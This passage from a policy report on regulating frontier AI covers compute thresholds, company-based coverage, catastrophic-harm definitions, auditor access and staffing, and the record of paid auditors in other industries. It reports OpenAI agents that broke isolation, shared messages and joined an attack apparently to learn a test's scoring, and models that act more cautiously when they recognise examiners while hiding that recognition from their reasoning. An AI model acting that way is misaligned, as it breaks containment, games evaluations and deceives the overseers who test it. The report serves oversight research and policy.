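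100,000 × 10^15 × 0.35 × 7,776,000 ≈ 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP

A developer with 10,000 of the same chips would reach 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days.

| Law or bill | Test for the model | Test for the company | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk duties | More than 10^25 FLOP, or designation by the Commission | None | In force |
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 FLOP | Revenue above $500 million in the previous year, for most duties | In force |
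| New York RAISE Act | Same as California | Same as California | From January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same as California | Same as California | From January 2027; audits from 2028 |
| FRONTIER Act (July text) | More than 10^26 FLOP | Over three years, revenue above $50 million and $1 billion spent on AI (large); revenue above $5 billion and $10 billion spent (very large) | Not passed |
| California SB 1047 | More than 10^26 FLOP and $100 million in compute; or fine-tuning such a model with at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP for more than $10 million | None | Vetoed in 2024 |

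The larger run crosses every compute threshold in the table. It also meets SB 1047's cost test, since 216 million chip-hours would cost about $390 million at $1.80 each, the rental price that Heim and Koessler assumed. In California, New York and Illinois, the developer would have the full duties if its annual revenue was $2 billion, but only the lighter ones if it was $100 million.

The smaller run triggers only the EU's systemic-risk duties, but the three state laws add any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to the original total. If the developer then rented 100,000 chips for reinforcement learning, it would cross 10^26 operations after about 24 days.

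These laws leave out companies that only build on someone else's model. New York's act imposes no duties on a company that merely uses, hosts or licenses a model, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The act also exempts academic research at the state's accredited universities.

The choice between 10^25 and 10^26 greatly changes how many models are covered. Using estimates by the research group Epoch AI, CSIS counted three models above 10^26 in May 2026 (xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5) and around fifteen between the two thresholds. On those estimates the state laws would cover only two developers, yet New York also expects Anthropic to register. Outsiders often have to guess a model's training compute, which its developer knows.

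California and New York do not require developers to publish how much compute they used to train a model. New York's oversight office could ask for this figure in the registration statement, because the act lets the office add to what the statement must contain. In the EU, a developer must notify the Commission when its model meets the systemic-risk test. Without such a duty, a state cannot easily tell whether a company that reports nothing has stayed below 10^26 operations or crossed that threshold.

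### Why the threshold is losing its grip

GPT-4.5 is on CSIS's list, but GPT-5, a more capable model that OpenAI released later in 2025, is not. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used less compute to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5 because it concentrated on post-training a smaller model.

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) dates this change to OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, the month Newsom vetoed SB 1047. OpenAI had trained o1 with reinforcement learning to reason through a problem before answering, and the model did better the longer it worked. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, though it almost certainly took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. Other leading developers soon copied the approach.

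Post-training now takes a larger share of training compute than it used to. Heim and Koessler had advised regulators to count only pre-training, because fine-tuning usually added about 1 percent to pre-training compute and rarely more than 14 percent. By mid-2025, according to Ball and Ramakrishnan, observers put post-training at 10 to 20 percent of the total. When xAI launched Grok 4 that July, it presented a chart showing about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training. The states were therefore right to count both pre-training and post-training.

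In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) describe other ways to build capable models with less training compute. One is knowledge distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on the outputs of a stronger one. They estimate that distillation and related methods can cut the compute needed by up to about a factor of ten, so a distilled model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP might match one that would otherwise need 2 × 10^26. The states count further training of an existing model, but a distilled model is new, so the compute used to train the stronger model probably does not count. Developers can also enlarge a trained model instead of starting again, which reduces the compute needed by 20 to 76 percent.

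New York's legislators first passed a version of the RAISE Act that covered models distilled from frontier models, according to A&O Shearman's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. CSIS thinks they were reacting to R1, a model that the Chinese developer DeepSeek released in January 2025 and reportedly trained for only $6 million. They dropped the clause from the final act. CSIS suggests they had realised that developers could build small, powerful models in ways the clause would not cover.

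Compute used to run a model is even harder to cover with a training threshold. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times more compute on each answer can usually replace about a hundredfold increase in training compute. The model from the smaller run might then perform like one trained with 2.7 × 10^27 FLOP. Few customers would pay 100 times as much for an ordinary answer, but a government-backed hacking team might pay that for one working attack. None of the laws in the table counts this compute.

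As chips get cheaper, more companies could cross a fixed compute threshold. Heim and Koessler cite research showing that the compute a dollar buys doubles about every 2.1 years. At that rate, a training run using 10^26 operations that cost $70 million in 2024 would cost about $10 million by 2030, which companies far behind the frontier could afford. Officials would then have reason to raise the threshold to exclude harmless models, but also to lower it because better methods make small models more dangerous, so no single number can solve both problems.

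What counts toward the total is also open to dispute. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether a developer should count a run twice if it fails and has to restart, and what happens when a model keeps learning after release. The preamble of the EU Act counts the compute used to generate synthetic training data, while the state laws do not mention it, so the same model could have different totals under EU and state law. Heim and Koessler thought such details hardly mattered because the compute used in the largest runs was growing fourfold each year. That is true for leading developers, which would pass any fixed threshold within months, but the details do matter for a company that plans to stay just below the threshold.

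### Adding models by designation

In the EU, the Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk even if its training compute is below the threshold of 10^25 FLOP, and it can change the threshold without new legislation. A developer whose model is above the threshold can argue that the model does not pose such a risk.

California considered a much weaker version in a draft of SB 53, which would have required the attorney general to tell legislators if smaller developers could cause substantial catastrophic risk. Covering those developers would still have taken a new law. The final act leaves the question to a yearly review by the Department of Technology, first due by 1 January 2027. The review must consider whether companies can tell in advance that the law will apply to them, and whether outsiders can verify it. These criteria favour compute as the measure, since one that tracks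 danger better would probably be harder to predict and check.

Designation works only once officials know that a model is dangerous. For an open-weight model, that could be weeks after publication, when thousands of people have copies. Designation also makes the law less predictable for small developers, which might discover after release that they should have written a safety framework.

Lawmakers could stop using compute as a proxy and cover any model with specified dangerous abilities, as the June executive order does for cyberattacks. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that developers would then have a reason not to look for those abilities, since finding one would make them subject to the law. The objection is weaker if government staff do the testing, but officials would first need the right to examine models that might turn out to be exempt. Heim and Koessler's two-step approach suits this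 case because it uses compute to determine which developers must allow tests, then uses the test results to determine which safeguards they need.

### Covering companies instead of models

Ball, who became a White House adviser after writing the paper, and Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, would base coverage on the company. Their sample text covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development last year, or plans to spend that much this year. They compare AI companies to banks, which governments regulate as institutions because a failure in a bank's processes can make a safe product risky overnight. A medicine, by contrast, rarely becomes more dangerous because of what its manufacturer does after shipping it.

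This approach covers dangers that do not come from any particular model, which a regulator looking at one model at a time could miss. A spy might steal a secret training method, or an employee might sabotage the systems that monitor AI agents. Two models might also be more dangerous together, for example if one can act independently and the other can explain how to make a pathogen.

It would also avoid arguments over what counts as a new or substantially modified model. The company would report at fixed intervals, rather than at each launch, on dangerous abilities in any of its models, and give extra notice before a decision likely to increase the danger. That would help with models that developers use only internally, which are never launched.

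A company could try to avoid the rule by splitting its spending among subsidiaries. Courts and regulators already have ways to treat related companies as one, and the state laws count affiliates' revenue together. There are perhaps five to ten American firms at the frontier, so such a split would be easy to notice.

The state laws and the FRONTIER Act combine both approaches, since each applies its financial test only to developers with a model above 10^26 FLOP. A developer that spent $20 billion without training any single model above that threshold would not be covered by any of them. Michigan's HB 4668, a pending bill that CSIS describes, would replace the compute threshold with cost thresholds. It would cover a model that took more than $5 million of compute if its developer had spent more than $100 million on compute in the previous 12 months, which would bring in the small, cheap models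 of large developers.

Spending is a better test than revenue. Legislators use revenue to protect companies that cannot afford to comply, but a company that spends $1 billion a year can afford an audit. A laboratory could raise $3 billion from investors, train a very capable model and sell nothing. If training used more than 10^26 FLOP, the state laws would treat the laboratory as a small frontier developer, and the FRONTIER Act would put it in the lowest tier because it had less than $50 million in revenue. Ball and Ramakrishnan's text would cover it in full.

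However, if knowledge spreads until a model well behind the frontier can help someone build a biological weapon, a rule that covers only the biggest spenders would miss most of the companies that could make such a model. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that they have no "very good answer" to this. They suggest making infrastructure more resistant to attack, partly by using frontier models for defence. They doubt that governments could restrict the possession of powerful models without endangering personal liberty.

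Open-weight models widen the gap. Anyone can download one and fine-tune it to remove its safeguards, often cheaply. California and New York define a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, enough compute to cross the threshold, so someone who fine-tunes a published model for a few hours does not qualify. SB 1047 would have covered only fine-tuning that cost more than $10 million. The law still covers the original developer, but that developer may have no contact with the person who altered the model.

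Foreign developers can meet the same tests. The New York State Senate's text applies to models that operate even partly in New York, wherever their developers are based. But it may be impossible to establish a foreign developer's revenue and compute. A Chinese company that publishes neither figure would be covered only in theory, if at all, and the state would need a way to make it answer questions.

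### Which harms should count

California, New York and Illinois define catastrophic risk in almost the same words. Both deaths and serious injuries count towards the threshold of 50 people, but all the harm must come from a single incident in which a model does one of three things: gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime, such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight; or escapes the control of its developer or user. In New York, a fall in a company's share price does not count as damage.

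Suppose a chatbot encourages 60 vulnerable users to seriously injure themselves over a year. Although more than 50 people have been badly hurt, these laws would not require the developer to assess that risk, because the injuries happened in separate incidents and in none of the three ways the laws cover. In the EU, the developer would have to report serious harm to even one person's health if its model was involved, and signatories of the Code of Practice must also assess the risk of harmful manipulation.

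The narrow definition focuses a small regulator on harm that money cannot repair, gives companies a fairly clear list of harms to test for, and limits political abuse. An official who can punish a developer for bias or manipulation has some power over what a model tells people, and the Trump administration's plan to buy only models that reflect "objective truth" shows how easily the party in office could use that power for its own ends.

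Critics of the narrow approach can answer that millions of people already use these products, while the catastrophes are still hypothetical. Companies have less reason to prevent harm that a law does not cover, and victims of discrimination may never learn that a model was involved.

Heim and Koessler would address many of these harms through other laws. Bias in hiring depends on how an employer uses a model, and a small program that sorts job applications can discriminate as badly as a frontier model. A compute threshold therefore makes no sense for discrimination, and the EU Act instead regulates hiring systems by their purpose. ZwillGen (2025) notes that American states have also tended to use separate bills for companion chatbots, mental health treatment and automated decisions.

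Rules on how AI is used can cover too much. Ball and Ramakrishnan's example is HB 1709, a Texas bill that legislators considered until March 2025. It would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI that had a material effect on someone's access to work, credit or other services. A company that advertised a job on social media might have needed both, because an algorithm decides who sees the advertisement. Much of this problem came from the bill's vague definition of a decision, though Ball and Ramakrishnan treat it as a weakness of regulating uses in general. A short list of covered uses, such as hiring and lending, would avoid most of the problem.

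A model that manipulates users, for example by flattering them or deepening their delusions, may do so in every product that contains it. The companies that build those products cannot retrain the model. Only its developer can fix the cause, so the duty to prevent manipulation belongs in a law on models. The number of users is a better test than compute for deciding which models to cover, because a small model with 100 million users could do more of this harm than a frontier model with 10,000. Bommasani and colleagues mention user numbers as a possible threshold, and advise legislators to be ready to change what a threshold measures as well as its value.

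Didech's *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, an Illinois bill, similarly covers both frontier developers and large chatbot providers, and would require each to publish a plan for public safety and child protection. A chatbot company could therefore have duties because of the people who use its product, even if it had never trained a frontier model.

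## Who has the access, skill and staff to check

Even a law that covers the right developers depends on the capacity of whoever examines them. In June 2026 OpenAI proposed a federal framework in which CAISI would have to evaluate frontier models before release. CAISI could not block a model, and the developer could release it if CAISI ran out of time. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), a commentary for the think tank Institute for Security and Technology, concludes that the requirement would constrain developers only as far as CAISI had the capacity to carry out the evaluations. Gottheimer's bill would likewise depend on the NSA's capacity.

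### What an auditor can learn at each level of access

In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Casper, Ezell and colleagues classified the kinds of access an auditor can have. With black-box access, the auditor types in questions and reads the answers, as a customer would. Grey-box access adds some of the model's internals, such as the probability it gives to each possible next word. With white-box access, the auditor can follow the computation behind an answer and retrain the model. Outside-the-box access covers the developer's documents, code, training data and test results.

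If a model refuses all 500 of a tester's questions about making a dangerous pathogen, it may lack the knowledge, or it may have the knowledge and have learned to refuse. Black-box tests cannot reliably distinguish the two. A white-box auditor can retrain the model on harmless examples until it stops refusing, then ask again. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested such attacks on models from which researchers had tried to remove dangerous knowledge. Sixteen steps of retraining undid the best removal methods, while training a model from scratch takes many thousands.

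| Access | What it can establish | What it cannot establish |
|---|---|---|
| Querying the model | That the model does something dangerous when asked in a certain way | That it would refuse if asked differently |
| Examining and altering its internals | Whether a dangerous ability remains behind the refusals | How the company will use the model |
| Company documents and logs | Which tests staff ran, what they found and who approved the release | Whether the records are complete |
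| Conversations with staff | How people apply the rules, and which records to ask for | Anything staff do not know or are afraid to say |

Documents are of little use without people to explain them. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, thinks that an auditor with a million documents gets no further than one with none. "These auditors need access to people, primarily," he says in Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*

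Deeper access also creates more opportunities for a leak. Casper and colleagues suggest that auditors could run their analyses through an interface that does not let them copy the model. Governments could also require security clearances, which would rule out many people with the right skills.

### The possible checkers

CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's budget, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that CAISI also has a $10 million loan spread over two years, and that UK AISI has more than three times as many staff. The table compares these two bodies with the other candidates.

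| Checker | Money | Staff | Right to examine a model | Clearances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSA | Classified | Tens of thousands of people at its headquarters site; number testing models not public | None in law; developers volunteer | Yes |
| CAISI | About $15 million this year, including the loan | Less than a third of UK AISI's | None in law; voluntary agreements | Can test in classified settings |
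| UK AISI | About $80 million a year | More than 100 technical staff in 2025 | None in law; voluntary agreements | Works with British security agencies |
| EU AI Office | Part of the Commission's budget | About 140 planned in 2024, few of them on safety | Yes, under the AI Act | No general access to US secrets |
| METR | Mainly donations, including about $17 million pledged in 2024 | A few dozen in 2025 | By contract | Not as a rule |
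| Large accounting firms | Client fees | About 1.5 million across the four largest | By contract; by law in Illinois from 2028 | Some staff, for government work |

The NSA is the strongest candidate for tests that involve military secrets. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, describes it as the only federal agency with the skill and staff to attack the best models in tests. He reports that it examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. After at least three companies reported unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption, officials asked them to pause that work, though VandeHei could not establish whether all of them did. His sources are mostly unnamed, but if he is right, the federal government already has something close to pre-release review, under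 an order that rules out mandatory licensing.

Outsiders cannot judge how well that review works. The government finished its testing framework by early August and has kept it confidential, and neither officials nor companies have to publish results or disclose who took part, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

The NSA also has its own interests. Its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said in August that the agency was seeking "access to all the models", partly to adopt the technology faster (ExecutiveGov's *Tim Kosiba*). The NSA breaks codes, so it may find a model that weakens encryption useful as well as dangerous. The programme also excludes open-weight models.

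CAISI lacks money and influence more than skill. Transformer reports that people in the field widely credit it with some of the strongest technical talent in Washington. By May it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, and developers often supplied versions with safeguards reduced or removed (NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*). Its staff apparently tested an Anthropic model days before the June export directive took it offline, but their findings seem to have had little effect on the decision.

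Politics has also weakened the centre. The White House forced out its director in April after four days, and his successor resigned within months. In June officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments, according to people familiar with the matter cited in Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the government had recently asked the centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, to report informally to a White House office. Some public work continues through partners such as the data company Scale AI, which worked with the centre to publish DualChem, a set of tests for chemistry risks, in October (FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026)).

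UK AISI has no regulatory powers either, but it has more public results. Transformer notes that the safety documents for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and none found by CAISI. The comparison may be unfair to CAISI, since companies choose what to list and some American findings may be secret. UK AISI's interim director came from GCHQ, the British counterpart of the NSA, and the institute works with the National Cyber Security Centre. Its weakness is that the leading developers are American and could stop cooperating.

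Of these bodies, only the EU's AI Office can compel a frontier developer to hand over a model. The Office would have to get much of its testing skill from outside. In 2025 the Commission invited bids for contracts worth about €9 million to help it assess risks such as cyberattacks and loss of control.

METR and other specialist nonprofits have the closest access, but only when developers invite them. If five developers each wanted six embedded METR employees, as Anthropic has, METR would need 30 people for that work alone.

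Accounting and certification firms have plenty of staff, but few can test a frontier model. In January 2025 the certification firm Schellman confirmed that Anthropic's management of AI met the international standard ISO 42001. Such a certificate covers a company's procedures for identifying and handling risks, not what its models can do. Chiodo argues that an audit team must match the development team role for role, because a team can't audit work that none of its members understand.

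### How many staff a government would need

None of these bodies combines a legal right of access with enough specialists to use it fully. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, looked to other industries for a better division of labour. They compared nine auditing regimes, all but one of them American:

- aircraft, medical software and radio devices
- company accounts and securities ratings
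- cybersecurity at nuclear plants, power grids and defence contractors
- large online platforms, under EU law.

They rated each industry high, medium or low on seven factors, using rough indicators such as salaries for the scarcity of skills and news coverage for public concern. Then they compared the ratings with how much of the auditing public bodies did themselves. Public bodies did more when failures could badly harm outsiders, the risks were uncertain, companies' claims were expensive to verify, the evidence was sensitive and a few companies dominated the market. Private auditors did most of the work on accounts and radio devices, where there is more to audit and mistakes do less harm.

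Stein and colleagues concluded that public bodies, or experts they appoint, should run AI tests that concern critical risks, need access to a model's internals or reveal sensitive information. Private firms could audit a developer's governance and security and run standard benchmarks, with a public body accrediting and supervising them. On this view, a private firm could carry out an Illinois compliance audit, but the government should test whether a model can help build a weapon.

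One staffing estimate for AI oversight is based on the number of public auditors in other industries relative to revenue. American aviation had about 1,800 public auditors and $63 billion in revenue, or 29 auditors per billion dollars. Applied to a generative AI industry worth $25 billion in 2024, that ratio gives about 720 auditors. The ratio for medical devices gives about 160, and the ratio for nuclear cybersecurity gives almost 1,700.

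A second estimate used the staff time each task would take. Reviewing a developer's quality-management system might take one to three people two to eight weeks. Four demanding kinds of model test, such as expert attempts to draw out weapons knowledge, could each take 10 to 100 people one month. If five developers each released four major models or updates a year, those tests alone would need 800 to 8,000 person-months, or about 70 to 670 full-time staff.

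Stein and colleagues concluded that a jurisdiction the size of the United States would need hundreds of staff. At $300,000 each per year, including equipment, 300 staff would cost $90 million a year. Obernolte has suggested that CAISI will eventually need closer to $100 million a year, though his pending bill provides only $20 million, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. A larger budget might not be enough, because the experts CAISI needs can easily earn more at private companies, as the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the same hearing.

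The paper acknowledges that the revenue method is crude. If AI revenue quadrupled, the aviation ratio would imply a need for almost 2,900 auditors, even if the number of models stayed the same. The comparison also describes how industries divide auditing, but doesn't measure whether the arrangement works. Aviation ranks high for government involvement, yet the Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing's own employees do much of the certification work for the 737 MAX, two of which crashed, killing 346 people.

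The conclusion about tests of dangerous abilities is more reliable than the staff numbers because it follows from secrecy and the small number of developers. Khan similarly suggests that, with about five frontier companies, government assessments could be faster and more independent than a private assessment industry built from scratch.

### The Hugging Face break-in as a test

Hugging Face disclosed the July break-in on the 16th, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. On 26 August OpenAI published a technical report, and two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, published their findings. The investigators had little more than five weeks, and METR called its investigation "brief".

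After a short investigation, METR reported that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Findings like these depend on the developer's records, which no law entitled METR to see.

METR was more cautious about motive. The agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test's scoring worked, and less to steal the answers. Investigators can infer an agent's aim from its messages and written reasoning, but that reasoning may not fully explain its behaviour.

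Studying one break-in also could not establish how often OpenAI had lost control of its agents at other times. Bonta has since subpoenaed OpenAI to find out, but says it answered with fragments. The nonprofits had the skill to interpret the evidence, but they were there by invitation. A public body with the power to demand logs and staff who could read them would have been better placed than either Bonta or the nonprofits. The Associated Press reports that CAISI has kept a low profile on the year's AI cyberattacks.

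### Whether tests can support a verdict

Even with more staff and access, auditors would still have weak tools. They learn little from a test that every new model passes. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had reached the top of the range on most of its automated tests of the ability to do AI research, so the scores could not show how far the model's ability exceeded what the tests could measure. Anthropic relied mainly on asking 16 of its staff whether the model could soon replace a junior researcher, and none thought so.

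Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies evaluations, told the Associated Press that older methods of testing AI agents would check only the result, for example whether an agent had booked the right flight. An agent could pass even if it had shared the customer's card details with the wrong website along the way. To catch such mistakes, an auditor has to examine every step, which takes far more time.

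A model may also behave differently when it recognises an examiner. Krywko reports that in August 2026 the research nonprofit Transluce gave models the same tasks while varying who the user appeared to be. When the user appeared to work for an AI company, models tended to answer more cautiously and reason at greater length, though the effects were small on average. The change in behaviour has become harder to detect because newer models no longer reveal in their written reasoning that they have recognised the user, as older ones sometimes did. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, says, "We don't really know how to solve it as a field."

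Chiodo proposes sampling what a model does in real use, when it has no sign that it is being watched. This would show its behaviour more accurately than a staged test, but Steinhardt objects that sampling does not help anticipate new problems. If a model can cause a catastrophe, an auditor who waits for bad behaviour in ordinary use may find it too late.

The third difficulty is statistical. One successful break-in proves that a model can break into a network. Failures prove much less. Suppose a model fails in 300 independent runs. If its true success rate were 1 percent, it would still fail every time with a probability of

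0.99^300 ≈ 0.05

so the tester can be 95 percent confident only that the rate is below about 1 percent. Over a million similar attempts, that could still mean 10,000 successes. To bring the limit down to one in a million, the tester would need about 3 million failures in a row. Even this assumes that the runs resemble real use and that the model behaves the same way in both.

These problems are worst for the dangers that are hardest to reproduce in a test. Khan finds no agreed way to measure loss of control or how much AI systems speed up their own development. A columnist in Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* writes that few people expect anyone to be able to truly certify a model as safe. The columnist compares AI with the aircraft of the 1920s, which became safe over decades of accidents and research.

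Testers can still reach narrower verdicts, such as that a model has a dangerous ability or that specific safeguards held for three weeks against a specific team. An authority could reasonably restrict a model based on the first finding. The second is weak evidence that a model is safe, and a licensing agency would need to say how much testing it considered enough. Compliance auditors mostly avoid this problem because they can check logs to see whether a company ran the tests it promised.

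### Limits that every form of regulation shares

Guha, Lawrence and colleagues argued in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (2024) that disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing all face the same technical and institutional obstacles. Whichever one a government chooses, it has to define AI without including ordinary data analysis. It needs measures of qualities such as safety and fairness, which experts disagree on. It also has to give an agency the authority and staff to enforce the rules.

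AI rules may not achieve what regulators want. A licence might do little about a harm that comes from how customers use a model. Goals can also conflict, since an agency that wants companies to test for racial bias may need them to collect data on race, which privacy rules discourage. A law that promises safety, fairness, accuracy and privacy together leaves officials to decide later how to trade them off.

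Choosing a lighter rule does not free a government from the shortage of skill. New York can make a developer publish its safety framework, but someone in the state still has to judge whether the framework is any good. Private auditors would need the same measurements that CAISI lacks, and a licensing agency would need them before every launch.

These obstacles affect some options more than others. A licensing agency has to decide whether a model is safe, and a mistake means approving a dangerous model or keeping a harmless one off the market. Disclosure is easier to run because officials can receive an incident report and postpone that decision.

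Guha and colleagues recommended systems for reporting harmful incidents, along with public oversight of auditors. Both would help officials prepare. Preparation in the United States has been slow. CAISI received $10 million for fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, FedScoop reports.

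## Does a checker paid by the checked stay honest

Private auditors could supply some of the staff that governments lack. But in Illinois, under the FRONTIER Act, and under the White House Accord, the developer chooses and pays its auditor. Factories, employers, listed companies, and makers of aircraft and medical implants have had similar arrangements for years, with mixed results at best.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

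The best evidence comes from a randomised experiment in western India. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's environmental regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, to change how auditors got their work (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

Since 1996 Gujarat had required highly polluting plants to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visited three times, measured air and water pollution, and sent the readings to the plant and the board. The rules looked strict because the board recertified audit teams every two years, an audit firm could serve the same plant for at most three years in a row, and an auditor who filed false reports could lose its certification.

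In practice, a plant could look for a lenient auditor. Plants that reported a payment paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480), while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000 rupees, so some auditors probably took no samples.

The researchers identified 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat that had to have audits. They randomly put about half of them under a new system for 2009 and 2010, which differed in four ways:

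- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- The auditor received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund.
- Engineering colleges re-measured a random fifth of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

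Towards the end, the colleges also made surprise checks at some plants under the old system. There, auditors had reported that only 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but the colleges found that 59 percent did. Almost three quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75 and 100 percent of the limit, compared with 19 percent of the colleges' readings. Across all pollutants, 29 percent of audit readings falsely showed that a plant had complied.

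The new system cut these false reports by about 80 percent. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more pollution at plants they had been assigned than at plants that had hired them, so the difference came from the firms' incentives and not from better firms joining the scheme. Some auditors still underreported pollution. Thirty-nine percent of their particle readings fell just under the limit, compared with 14 percent of the re-checks.

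Plants also polluted less. About six months after the last audit, pollution at the plants in the new system was lower by 0.21 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely readings vary between plants. The reduction came mainly from water pollution and from the dirtiest plants, and it shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers capped the most extreme readings. The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. The board's enforcement probably explains why the dirtiest plants improved most while compliance hardly rose. The board threatened closure or cut off the power in fewer than 10 percent of cases when a plant was slightly over a limit, but in more than 70 percent when a plant exceeded it tenfold.

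Duflo and colleagues introduced three of the four changes together, so they could not separate the effects of all four. But reported pollution jumped when pay for accuracy began in the second year, which suggests that the bonus helped. The experiment lasted only two years, and over a longer period the re-checkers might start colluding with the auditors. About 30 percent of the plants filed no audit under either system.

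### Hiring software in New York City

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain AI software to score or rank job applicants to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor measures racial and sex bias, and the employer must publish the results. Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, recruited 155 students to look for these audits as a job seeker would, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. Of 391 employers, 18 had posted an audit and 13 had posted the required notice to applicants. Among the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit.

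The other employers did not necessarily break the law. The law covers only software that decides alone, outweighs every other factor or overrules people's conclusions, and each employer judges whether its own software does so. An employer with no audit may use no such software, may have decided that the law does not apply, or may be ignoring it. The researchers call this "null compliance". When they asked employers, 23 of the 26 that replied said the law did not apply to them.

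The audits that did appear were mostly favorable. Auditors report an impact ratio, which is the rate at which the software selects one group divided by the rate for the most-selected group. If the software advances 40 percent of men and 30 percent of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. American regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination, and only nine of the 386 published ratios were that low. The tools may have been fair, but employers with bad results also had a reason to keep them private. A low ratio could help an applicant win a discrimination case, and losing one might cost an employer more than the law's maximum fine of $1,500 a day. So the published audits could be misleading even if every auditor was honest.

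Employers usually rent the software, and neither they nor their auditors can normally see the vendor's training data. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the city's rules also left auditors to decide how to get access to the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review that called the city's enforcement of its AI hiring law over the first two years "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, had checked 32 companies and found one problem, while the state's auditors found at least 17, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a post by an IT services company. The department had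 received only two complaints in two years, but this may not mean that applicants were satisfied, because the city correctly routed only three of the 12 test calls that the state's auditors made to report a problem.

The agency struggled most to find violations when employers neither disclosed their software nor posted an audit, according to the Comptroller's summary, reposted by the local news site 100 Percent Bronx (2025). The law relied on complaints, so it worked worst against the employers who disclosed the least. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the agency agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

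### Company accounts after Enron

In 2000, the year before Enron collapsed, its auditor Arthur Andersen earned about $52 million from the company, more than half of it for consulting and other services. A strict audit would have put all of that income at risk.

Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Independent directors, not managers, now hire a listed company's auditor and set its fee, though the company still pays it. Auditors cannot sell many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit, and the partner in charge of an audit must hand it over after five years. The act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects the largest audit firms every year and smaller ones at least every three years, and can fine or bar them. Duflo and colleagues note that three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had supported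 making companies change audit firms regularly, but Congress did not require it.

More than two decades later, the inspectors still find many poor audits. In 39 percent of the audits they examined in 2024, the auditor had signed an opinion without enough evidence to support it, down from 46 percent in 2023. For the four largest firms the rate was 20 percent, down from 26. These rates probably overstate the problem, because inspectors deliberately pick many of the riskier audits. A deficient audit also doesn't mean the accounts were wrong.

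There is better evidence on whether inspections help. Some countries refused to let the PCAOB inspect auditors of US-listed companies on their territory. In 2016 Phillip Lamoreaux, an accounting scholar, compared these auditors with foreign auditors the board could inspect. The auditors open to inspection gave more warnings that a client might fail and reported more weaknesses in clients' controls, though the two groups had looked similar before inspections began. Countries did not refuse at random, so this evidence is weaker than the evidence from Gujarat, but it supports the same conclusion.

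Inspections work less well when the firm knows in advance what the inspectors will look at. KPMG hired staff from the PCAOB and obtained its confidential lists of audits due for inspection. In 2019 KPMG paid $50 million to settle SEC charges over this and over cheating by staff on training tests.

### Boeing's own employees

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long relied on manufacturers' engineers to check aircraft designs for it, partly because it cannot employ enough of its own. These engineers once reported directly to the FAA. Rules from 2005 let a manufacturer run its own unit of checkers, and Boeing's managers came to select and supervise the people who checked Boeing's designs.

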